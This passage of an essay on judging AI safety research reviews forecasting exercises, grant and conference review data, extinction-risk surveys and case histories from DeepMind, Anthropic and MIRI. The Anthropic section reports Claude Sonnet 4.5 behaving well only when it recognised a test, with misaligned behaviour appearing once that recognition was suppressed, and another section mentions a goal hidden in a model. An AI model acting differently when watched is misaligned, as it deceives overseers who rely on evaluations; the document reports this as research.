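Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, describes a similar exercise in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (2024). He was trying out workshop material with alignment researchers, who played Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players normally learn the rules by moving things around. Arnold asked them to look at a level without touching anything, write a complete plan for solving it, and give a probability for each step. He thought afterwards that the sessions illustrated the convenient assumptions Yudkowsky warned about.

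Three junior researchers did this separately. Each studied a level and decided that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They admitted that they wouldn't normally have believed the assumption, but gave it a 70% chance. When the plan failed, they found another assumption and gave that one about 70% too. All three failed three times, and only one ever lowered the figure, to 60%.

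If a calibrated forecaster gives nine independent plans a 70% chance each, the probability that they all fail is

0.3⁹ ≈ 0.00002, or about 1 in 51,000

With one of the nine at 60%, the chance of all nine failing is about 1 in 38,000. The results fit a much lower success rate. If the true rate were above about 28%, nine failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

But the attempts weren't independent, because a person who misunderstands a level will probably fail at it repeatedly. For example, a forecaster who faces eight puzzles might solve seven at the first attempt and fail three times on the eighth. If they gave each attempt a 70% chance of success, seven of their ten forecasts would come true, so they would be perfectly calibrated overall. The chance that three such forecasters are all on their bad puzzle is 1 in 512, which is still unlikely but a hundred times more likely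 than the first calculation suggests. Arnold also chose levels that were hard for these players, so they were more likely than usual to be on a bad one.

A forecaster like that should also lower the figure after each failure. If somebody had solved seven out of ten similar puzzles, two more failures would bring the record to 7 out of 12, or 58%, so the person who went down to 60% may have adjusted by a sensible amount. But these players had no such record on hard levels, so their initial 70% was too high and they should have lowered it faster.

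The exercise had three participants and no control group, and Arnold both ran it and reported it. He doesn't know whether the three had ever practised making calibrated forecasts. His girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results, including someone who was 90% sure of a plan that failed.

A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better overall. One person made a correct plan at the first attempt. Another failed but had given a suitably low probability of success. A third made three attempts, with about 50% confidence in each, and seems to have failed every time, which would happen to a calibrated forecaster one time in eight. This person was still shaken, because each mistake involved something they hadn't considered. Arnold doesn't say whether experience, pessimism or something else explains the group's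 better results, and the group was too small to tell.

He points out that puzzles can be harder than research because their designers make them deliberately counterintuitive, but easier because every puzzle has a solution and players find out at once whether they have it. The observation that most plausibly applies to research is that people say an assumption is unlikely and then rate it as likely because they need it. A researcher can check for this by giving each assumption a probability before she works out whether her plan depends on it.

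### Whether experts can tell which idea will work

Arnold expects researchers to become at least decent at predicting results in their own field, through trial and error and advice from mentors. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of ideas from published AI papers, removed the results, and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, including alignment, with five people on each pair. Each judgment took about nine minutes.

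The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what coin tosses would get. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate person on each topic, and together these people scored 60%. That score isn't evidence of skill, because they had picked these people using the same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs each, the highest scorer would get about 69% right on average.

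The experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the 75% figure is only weak evidence that the experts shared a sense of quality.

The sample is small enough that the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also harder than usual. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on past results scored 77% on their full set of 1,585 pairs but only 64% on these. Two ideas that researchers thought worth comparing in the same paper are also likely to be closer in quality than the researcher's three candidates. The result is therefore a strong reason to distrust her ranking of two detection methods after ten minutes' thought, but a weaker reason to doubt that a detection method is more likely to work than a theory of agency.

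People can also agree strongly and still predict no better than chance. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted the winners of 50 web experiments, in which a company shows visitors two versions of a page and measures which works better. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. Their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 experiments. Their judgments were so similar that together they carried about as much independent information as 1.8 people would. Web design is very different from AI safety, but the study shows how averaging can fail when experts have learned the same mistaken rules, in this case about what makes a page work.

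### What happens when people carry out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, started with research ideas about prompting language models, some written by human experts and some by an AI model. Experts had already rated these ideas. They then paid 43 researchers to each carry out a randomly assigned idea and write a short paper, which took about 103 hours per researcher. Another 58 experts rated the finished projects without knowing who or what had produced the ideas.

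| Average overall rating, out of 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 19 ideas from people | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 24 ideas from the AI model | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas had been rated higher than the human ideas on paper, but their ratings fell significantly more. They ended up with lower ratings than the human ideas, though with so few projects, this final difference could be due to chance.

The correlation between the ratings before and after matters more for choosing projects. For overall quality, it was 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. For excitement, it was 0.21 and −0.32, so the AI ideas that the first reviewers found more exciting tended to get lower excitement ratings from the second. By the earlier formula, with a correlation of 0.16, picking the best-rated of ten ideas gains about 0.25 standard deviations over picking at random, compared with 1.54 with perfect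 knowledge.

These correlations are very uncertain. With 19 ideas, a measured value of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later ratings were also noisy, because only four or five people reviewed each project, and noise makes any real relationship look weaker.

The reviewers' comments suggest that the early ratings were poor partly because several reviewers assumed the idea would work and rated how good the paper would be if it did. One wrote that the result was hard to predict and depended entirely on the experiments, but still called it a solid paper if they succeeded. This is like filling in the value of success in the researcher's table and forgetting to multiply by its probability. Her table has a separate column for whether the work succeeds, so she at least has to estimate that probability, even if she can't do it accurately. Grant reviewers also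 judge ideas before anyone has tried them, and their records cover many more projects.

Chen and colleagues ran the test closest to AI safety. They compared AI agents with 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in the field and had each written a paper on at least one of the study's problems. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven problems. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The AI agents found a better method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

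A method that improves all but one of the benchmarks still scores zero, so a zero doesn't mean the idea was useless. The comparison with the agents is also uneven, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people had one attempt each and never saw how it turned out. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The results are better evidence about first attempts than about people. Experienced safety researchers, working on problems they had published on, often proposed something that failed a strict test, and they had no chance to fix it.

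Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs of the agents from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. A run's starting idea therefore seems to have mattered less than the many rounds of trying and measuring that followed, at least when there is a score to improve and each attempt takes half an hour.

### Learning from results

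Several experiments with AI models suggest that training on real outcomes improves prediction. GPT-4.1 performed at chance on Wen and colleagues' task until they trained it on 6,000 past comparisons. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model in the same way. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. They didn't test people, and they used only pairs with a clear gap between the two results, so these figures aren't comparable with the human experts' 48.9%.

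*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of real experiments. When models could draw on records from the same research setting, the correlation between their predicted rankings and the true ones rose by 0.27. With a fixed number of experiments to run, they also found improvements that were 15.8% larger, compared with 11.6% larger when the records came from other settings. Adding this knowledge could help more than switching to a different model or letting the model think longer.

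A person won't see thousands of results in a career, and nobody has shown that people improve in the same way. But the finding is a reason to choose projects that produce results often and to write those results down. It doesn't help predict the final outcome, because no such record exists for that.

Dane Sherburn, whose checklist recommends rough estimates in microdooms, has since helped build *TasteVal*, a test of research judgment (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). The test recruited 24 experts for eight AI research tasks. The experts decided which experiments to run, an AI system wrote the code and reported the results, and the experts used these to choose the next experiment. AI models did the same tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each task to reach the same score, and cost about a thirtieth as much.

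Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test, TasteVal, covers only the last two, because every participant gets a fixed problem and a score to raise. They also chose tasks with quick feedback. The researcher could reasonably ask a leading model which experiment to run next on her detector, but TasteVal is no evidence that the model could tell her whether to build the detector or develop the theory.

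### Which procedures have support

| Procedure | Accurate prediction | Better choice of project | Honesty and persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating total impact | Some support for splitting extreme, uncertain quantities with answers people can check | None | None |
| Near-term goals | A hint, from children judging their own ability | None | Good support for effort and strategy on assigned tasks, with a risk of surrogation |
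| Matching plans to capability levels | None | None | None |
| Dignity | None | None | None directly, though Arnold's exercise suggests that the self-deception it warns against is real |

The middle column is empty because no experiment has had people choose projects by different procedures and then compared the projects. The closest evidence comes from studies of expert prediction, which show that experts guess badly when the candidates are close. This is a problem for near-term goals as well as impact estimates, because a researcher who picks a near-term goal before trying anything also has to guess which method will reach it. The evidence therefore best supports making a rough first choice, then trying several methods briefly, measuring each in more than one way, and basing the next deadline on how long the last project took.

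## Records and surveys of experts' judgments about research

The experiments on predicting AI results covered a few dozen ideas at a time. Funders and conferences have judged many thousands of projects, and some have later checked how those projects turned out. Their records contain counts of papers, citations and milestones, so they don't measure the final outcome either, but they cover years of actual decisions with money at stake.

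### What grant scores predict

The largest record comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Panels of scientists score each application, and the NIH turns the scores into percentiles, where zero is the best. Most of the money goes to the applications with the lowest percentiles.

Two analyses of the same NIH grants seem to contradict each other. The first followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse led to about 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on them. These comparisons control for field, year and the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so the panels' scores reflected more than the applicant's reputation.

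Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. The score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant is drawn from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time. Grants scoring 2 or better stood out, but from 3 to 20 the score was nearly useless as a predictor. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

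The two analyses found a relationship of about the same strength. In the full set, the average grant received 291 citations, with a large standard deviation of 574 because a few grants received thousands. Without adjusting for the applicant's record, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 18.6% fewer citations. That is 54 citations, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.09. Fang and colleagues' figures also give a correlation of 0.09.

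How much the scores matter depends on how they are used. A funder that makes thousands of grants should care about a 15% difference in the average. For a person choosing one project, luck matters far more than a difference of that size. By the earlier formula, picking the best-scored of ten projects with a correlation of 0.09 gains 0.14 standard deviations over picking at random, compared with 1.54 for perfect knowledge.

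An applicant's record may predict later publications better than reviewers do. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* describes an evaluation of 13,303 applications in which reviewers' scores had a minimal correlation with later publications. The strongest predictors were measures of the applicant's past output, such as citations and papers in leading journals. These measures help a funder choose among applicants, but they can't help the imaginary researcher choose among her three projects, because her record is the same for all of them.

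### The projects nobody funded

All these correlations come from funded applications, which all have good scores. Because those scores differ little, the correlations are lower than they would be among all applications, an effect statisticians call restricted range.

Suppose that, among all applications, scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later results, and both follow a bell curve. A funder accepts the top fifth. Scores within that fifth vary only 0.47 times as much as scores in general, so the correlation among funded projects is

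0.5 × 0.47 / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.47²) = 0.26

By the same formula, a correlation of 0.09 among the top fifth of applications would correspond to about 0.19 among all applications, if scores are equally informative at every level. That correlation is still weak, but it is the better guide for someone choosing from a list that may include some bad ideas.

Nobody can check this directly for grants, because a project without funding usually doesn't happen, or happens on a smaller scale. Conferences offer a better test, since people whose papers are rejected tend to publish them elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence chaired the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they searched for the papers submitted to that meeting to see how often each had been cited after seven years. They found all 414 accepted papers and 680 of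 the 1,264 rejected ones.

Reviewers' quality scores had a correlation with citations (on a logarithmic scale) of 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.05 among accepted papers, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Part of the gap arises because accepted papers' scores span a narrower range. If the scores were equally informative for both groups, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply only about 0.15 among accepted ones, and the remaining drop to 0.05 could be partly chance. Even so, the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

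Reviewers also answered a separate question about whether each paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

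Citations are a poor measure of research's value, especially in AI safety, where the hidden failures described earlier can be widely cited. A reviewer who judged perfectly which research reduces risk might still predict citations badly.

### Whether two groups would choose the same projects

A simpler test is whether experts agree with each other. If two panels read the same application and reach opposite decisions, at least one is wrong.

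In 2014, the NeurIPS chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26% of the total. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. As before, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite verdicts.

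The two committees agreed least about which of these papers were best. One chose 29 for special presentations, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviewing at another conference, ICLR, from its ordinary reviews. With three reviewers per paper, the study's simulated committees disagree about as often as the real ones did in 2021.

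Studies often report that grant reviewers agree more about weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for poorer applications and 33–35% of the time for the best. A low acceptance rate can produce much of a gap like this. If one committee rejects 77% of papers and a second rejects the same share at random, the second will reject 77% of the papers the first rejected but accept only 23% of those the first accepted. The actual figures for NeurIPS in 2021 were 85% and 49%, so compared with chance, the committees were more consistent about the papers they accepted.

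For grants, the broadest evidence on agreement is from Norway. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four funders. The reliability of one reviewer's score at the three smaller funders ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, which means that less than a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between applications that other reviewers would also see. Averaging several reviewers helps:

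reliability of an average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers. If r is 0.2, four reviewers give 0.5, and it takes twelve to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. The imaginary researcher would need to ask a dozen colleagues about her projects to get an average that another dozen would mostly reproduce.

Choosing better colleagues wouldn't fix the problem either. The Norwegian funders' hand-picked specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than average, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted less disagreement. Reviewers' lasting habits accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of it came from the particular application or was unexplained.

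Discussion can make this noise harder to see. A team including Elizabeth Pier recreated NIH panels with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017) reports their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05 because the panels had settled on different judgments. These figures probably understate how well reviewers do in general. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that the NIH had eventually funded all the applications, and reviewers might have agreed more if the set had included hopeless ones. Still, the researcher would learn more by collecting her colleagues' opinions separately than by having them discuss the question as a group.

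*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among experts who rated proposals for a European fellowship programme, and suggests that the proposals' high quality may partly explain it. If nearly every proposal scores around 90 out of 100, reviewers' scores will be close even if they would rank the proposals in completely different orders, so close scores are reassuring only when the proposals differ in quality.

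Consistent reviewers can also be consistently wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept papers based on how many references they list. Their decisions would match perfectly but be worthless. Cortes and Lawrence also see an advantage in inconsistent errors, because these give a good paper of an unfashionable kind some chance of acceptance. Agreement shows that reviewers' judgments contain little noise, but not whether they lean in one direction.

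People are not obviously better at judging their own work. In 2021, NeurIPS asked authors to estimate the chance that their papers would be accepted. The median estimate was about 70%, while the acceptance rate was about 26%. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, co-authors also disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better, even though they presumably knew the work well.

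### A funder that scored its own predictions

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, asks its staff to attach predictions to the grants they recommend. Unlike scores, which can only rank projects, these predictions can turn out true or false. Typical predictions give a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date, or an 80% chance that the funder will want to renew the grant. The predictions cover all the funder's causes, including farm animal welfare and pandemics.

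By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, found the scored predictions reasonably well calibrated, except that events staff considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time. There were only eight such predictions, but if five came true, a calibrated forecaster who had said 95% each time would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

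The staff were much worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster would score 0. About half of the predicted events happened, and someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, compared with the staff's 0.217.

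Their forecasts separated events about as well as sorting them into two equal piles, one in which 69% of events happen and one in which 31% do. The corresponding correlation between forecasts and results is about 0.38. That is far higher than the 0.09 for NIH scores, but staff were predicting things like hiring and renewals, which are easier to foresee than scientific influence. They made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, scored about the same, 0.21, on different questions.

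Prieto points out weaknesses in the record. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and could have given themselves the benefit of the doubt. Of the 1,345 predictions that were due, staff had marked only 743 true or false, and these may not be typical of the rest. GiveWell, another funder, also has incomplete records. It had results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, and judged its overall score reasonable.

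About half of Open Philanthropy's predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13% were for four years or more. The longer-range predictions weren't clearly less accurate, but the same may not be true of forecasts of research's effects, because staff chose what to predict and may have made long-range predictions only about things that change slowly.

A record like this can test only the first two columns of the researcher's table. Some of the published examples are also predictions of an opinion instead of an outcome, such as a 75% chance that a trusted expert will consider the work "very good" after two years. Experts often disagree, so whether that prediction comes true could depend on which expert the funder asks.

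### Experts and forecasters on extinction

Records of forecasts over decades would be more relevant, but there are few usable ones. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined past forecasting exercises and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were too vague to score.

From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. They forecast dangers to humanity and many shorter-term events, explained their reasoning and earned money for persuading each other. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, domain experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

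A project that removes a hundredth of that risk would avert 300 microdooms by the experts' estimate and 38 by the superforecasters'. This disagreement alone wouldn't change how the researcher's projects rank.

The gap hardly changed after four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will soon find out who was right. In support, they report that people very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

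Several participants blamed the format instead, though both explanations could be true. In the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one wanted live calls to examine disagreements properly, and another recalled forgetting the arguments while waiting more than a week for replies.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19%. The format of a question can also affect the answers. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk given as odds (such as 1 in 1,000) were about a million times lower than those given as percentages. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had tested this.

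By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

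Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%.

Taken alone, the Olympiad result favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. But somebody can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong about whether it will kill everyone, so the result doesn't show that the experts' 3% is more reliable too. When the institute compared each person's accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero.

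This doesn't show that both sides are equally right about extinction, because people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't had mostly made similar near-term forecasts. Checking those forecasts could hardly show which side was right. A useful test needs a question that will be answered soon and on which the two sides expect different answers. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for such questions, with answers due by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

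The tournament also tried a substitute for measuring accuracy directly: how well people predicted the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of extinction. They may be better forecasters, or they may only be better at knowing what other people think, which would make them no more right about AI than the people they were predicting.

### Whose opinion a survey collects

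Estimates of the danger from AI depend heavily on whom somebody asks:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Domain experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Worried group in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
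| 13 forecasters from Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no earlier catastrophe prevents it | 25% |
| Five MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey | Disaster | 66% to 98% |

The questions differ, and an existential catastrophe needn't kill everyone, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 500-fold. The institute chose the two groups in the follow-up because they disagreed, and people who expect disaster are more likely to work at MIRI. A survey of any one of these groups could find a strong consensus.

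Surveys about research priorities have the same problem in a milder form. The 2025 *Expert Survey* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy used ratings from 53 specialists to rank 105 research areas by importance and tractability. With so many areas, the ones at the top tend to be overrated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. If the average ratings are about as reliable as those of a Norwegian panel, say 0.5, a second group of similar specialists would on average put the top-ranked area only half as far ahead of the typical one.

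Repeating the survey would reduce this noise, but not any bias the specialists share. The researcher can still use the ranking to find areas she has overlooked, or to notice that specialists rate her favourite area far lower than she does. She shouldn't treat a difference of a few places as meaningful.

The 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* gives the theory of change for each agenda in the field, meaning how the work is supposed to help, and roughly estimates how many people work on it. It doesn't give the probability that the work will help, and nobody has gone back to score the entries. The staff estimates don't show how important people think an agenda is, since they may join it because it is tractable, fashionable or well funded.

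The list is most useful where theories of change conflict, as they do for pragmatic and ambitious interpretability. The researcher could find an agenda whose supporters would expect her detector to fail, and ask them what result would show the failure within a year. Their answer would give her something to check, which a count of the experts who agree with her would not.

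## Case histories from AI safety programmes

Grant records show what a project produced, but seldom why somebody chose it or why they stopped. Case histories can supply those reasons. Three research teams and one political donor have described their choices in enough detail to compare what they expected with what happened.

### Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the activity from them. When this works, many of the items correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or a tone of voice.

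Google DeepMind's interpretability team took up the method because it might let researchers turn any internal state of a model into a short list of readable items, which would make much of the rest of interpretability easier. In early 2024 the team judged its progress by how much of the model's performance remained when activity rebuilt from a given number of items replaced the original activity.

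An error of zero would have been very useful, but nobody expected to reach it, and nobody could say how useful a partial reduction would be. If a new design preserves 97% of the model's performance instead of 95%, the missing 3% might not matter, or it might contain exactly the information a lie detector needs. The measure also had no failing score, so every improvement looked like progress and no result would have given the team a reason to stop.

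During those months, the team showed that the method still worked on very large models, and they found better designs. But they learned little about whether the dictionary was useful until they began trying to use it.

In one test, the team expected a classifier built from a few readable items to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier trained on the raw activity. This was mostly false. Attempts to make a model forget particular knowledge also went badly. According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders performed worse than much simpler methods when researchers already had a concept in mind and wanted to detect or change it, but they were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. For example, they showed that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing, and they helped researchers uncover a goal that others had deliberately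 hidden in a model.

The team cut back its work on the method because the method, though not useless, didn't seem to justify the effort the whole field was putting into it.

Later results mostly support that decision. The team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that sparse autoencoders would help suppress an abstract concept such as a model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic needed to do that in 2025, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple subtraction. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders seemed better for spotting personal information in text, although they were outperformed on English-only data.

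The tests may have been slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. A task with a known answer is easy to score, but it favours methods for finding things researchers already know about. Testing discovery requires hiding an answer, which is hard to do realistically. In the hidden-goal exercise, the researchers could search a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the winning approaches amounted to sophisticated text search. The team's tests are therefore good evidence against sparse autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence about their value for discovery.

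The case shows that skilled researchers can spend half a year working on a measure with no link to any use. It doesn't settle whether ambitious interpretability was a mistake, because nobody knows what five more years would have produced, as the team concedes. One longtime critic, who had left interpretability out of a list of open safety problems in 2021, said the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He may be right, but he had doubted the whole field for years, so one correct prediction is modest evidence that he could have foreseen this particular failure.

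### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took its problem from the company's pre-release checks of Claude Sonnet 4.5, not from a list. The problem was that the 0% rate of misaligned behaviour described earlier was misleading, because the model picked the most ethical action available when it recognised a test.

Researchers had predicted this behaviour for years, but before 2025 they had seen only minor examples, such as a model remarking that a question looked like a memory test. Nobody could have studied it properly on earlier models. An obvious remedy was to write more realistic tests, but the model could also tell when another AI had written a text, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce such tests.

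Lindsey's team usually begins with an odd behaviour and tries whatever might explain it, without committing to a method or a score. Here the simple subtraction worked, partly suppressing the recognition and raising misaligned behaviour to about 8%.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves with real users, because the tests were contrived, the suppression was incomplete, and the subtraction may itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. The safe conclusion is that the 0% showed only how the model behaved in the tests, which is still important for a developer to know before releasing a model.

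The success of Lindsey's team complicates the lesson of the sparse autoencoder work. Google DeepMind's team blames its slow progress in 2024 on the lack of an objective task. But Lindsey's team, which uses such tasks mainly as a final check, followed its curiosity and produced the result that Google DeepMind's team cites as a model of useful interpretability.

The two cases are easier to reconcile if what matters is starting from a problem. Google DeepMind's team had a method and was looking for a use for it. Lindsey's team had a broken test and an approaching release, and would have used any method that fixed the test. His researchers didn't need a proxy task to check whether their work was useful, because they had a real one. On this reading, curiosity works well when the question already comes from outside the researcher, and a proxy task is a substitute when there is no such question.

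Other explanations fit equally well, including the five-person team's good judgment and its early access to new models. Nobody has published how many of the team's other investigations produced nothing useful. One success can show that research driven by curiosity is sometimes useful, but not how often.

The case suggests that the imaginary researcher's detection method is important, but that she is less likely to be first because she works outside a company. People inside the companies see each new problem months before she does, and this fix was so simple that whoever saw the problem first could solve it.

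### MIRI's change of work

MIRI has changed its strategy several times, as its 2024 strategy update describes. Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on how to make such systems safe. From about 2006 it built communities of people who cared about the problem. In 2013 it turned to mathematical research on the foundations of agency, the same kind of work as the researcher's theory. In 2017 it put most of its effort into a new programme that involved more engineering.

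In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and publishing its reasons for pessimism. Yudkowsky proposed aiming for dignity during this period.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, ahead of research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, but more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky had called in *TIME* for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and readers without technical backgrounds responded more reasonably than MIRI had expected. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and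 nuclear war. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. As a fallback, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. MIRI called such efforts "very unlikely to save us" but chose them because every other plan it knew of looked even less likely to work. It ranked the plans without quantifying their chances of success, and a ranking is enough to choose between them.

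Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, recorded her disagreement in the same document. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She also expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. People can check her view against events because she gave a time frame.

Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that it was an instant bestseller and that a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress. By late 2026 MIRI had also drafted a treaty, started a news channel about AI and compiled a memo of Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation. Its governance team had written six papers for a 2026 workshop.

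MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, short of its $6 million goal. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, but the 155 who returned gave 62% of the individual donations. MIRI then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. Together these sums come to $16.3 million, more than twice what MIRI spent in 2025.

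MIRI wanted governments to agree to a halt, and they have not. California and New York have passed AI safety laws, but these fall far short of a halt. New York's, for example, requires large developers to report incidents and follow a safety plan. Thiergart's doubt about regulation looks reasonable so far, although her colleagues could reply that they were preparing for a later opportunity and that her preferred strategy might have achieved even less.

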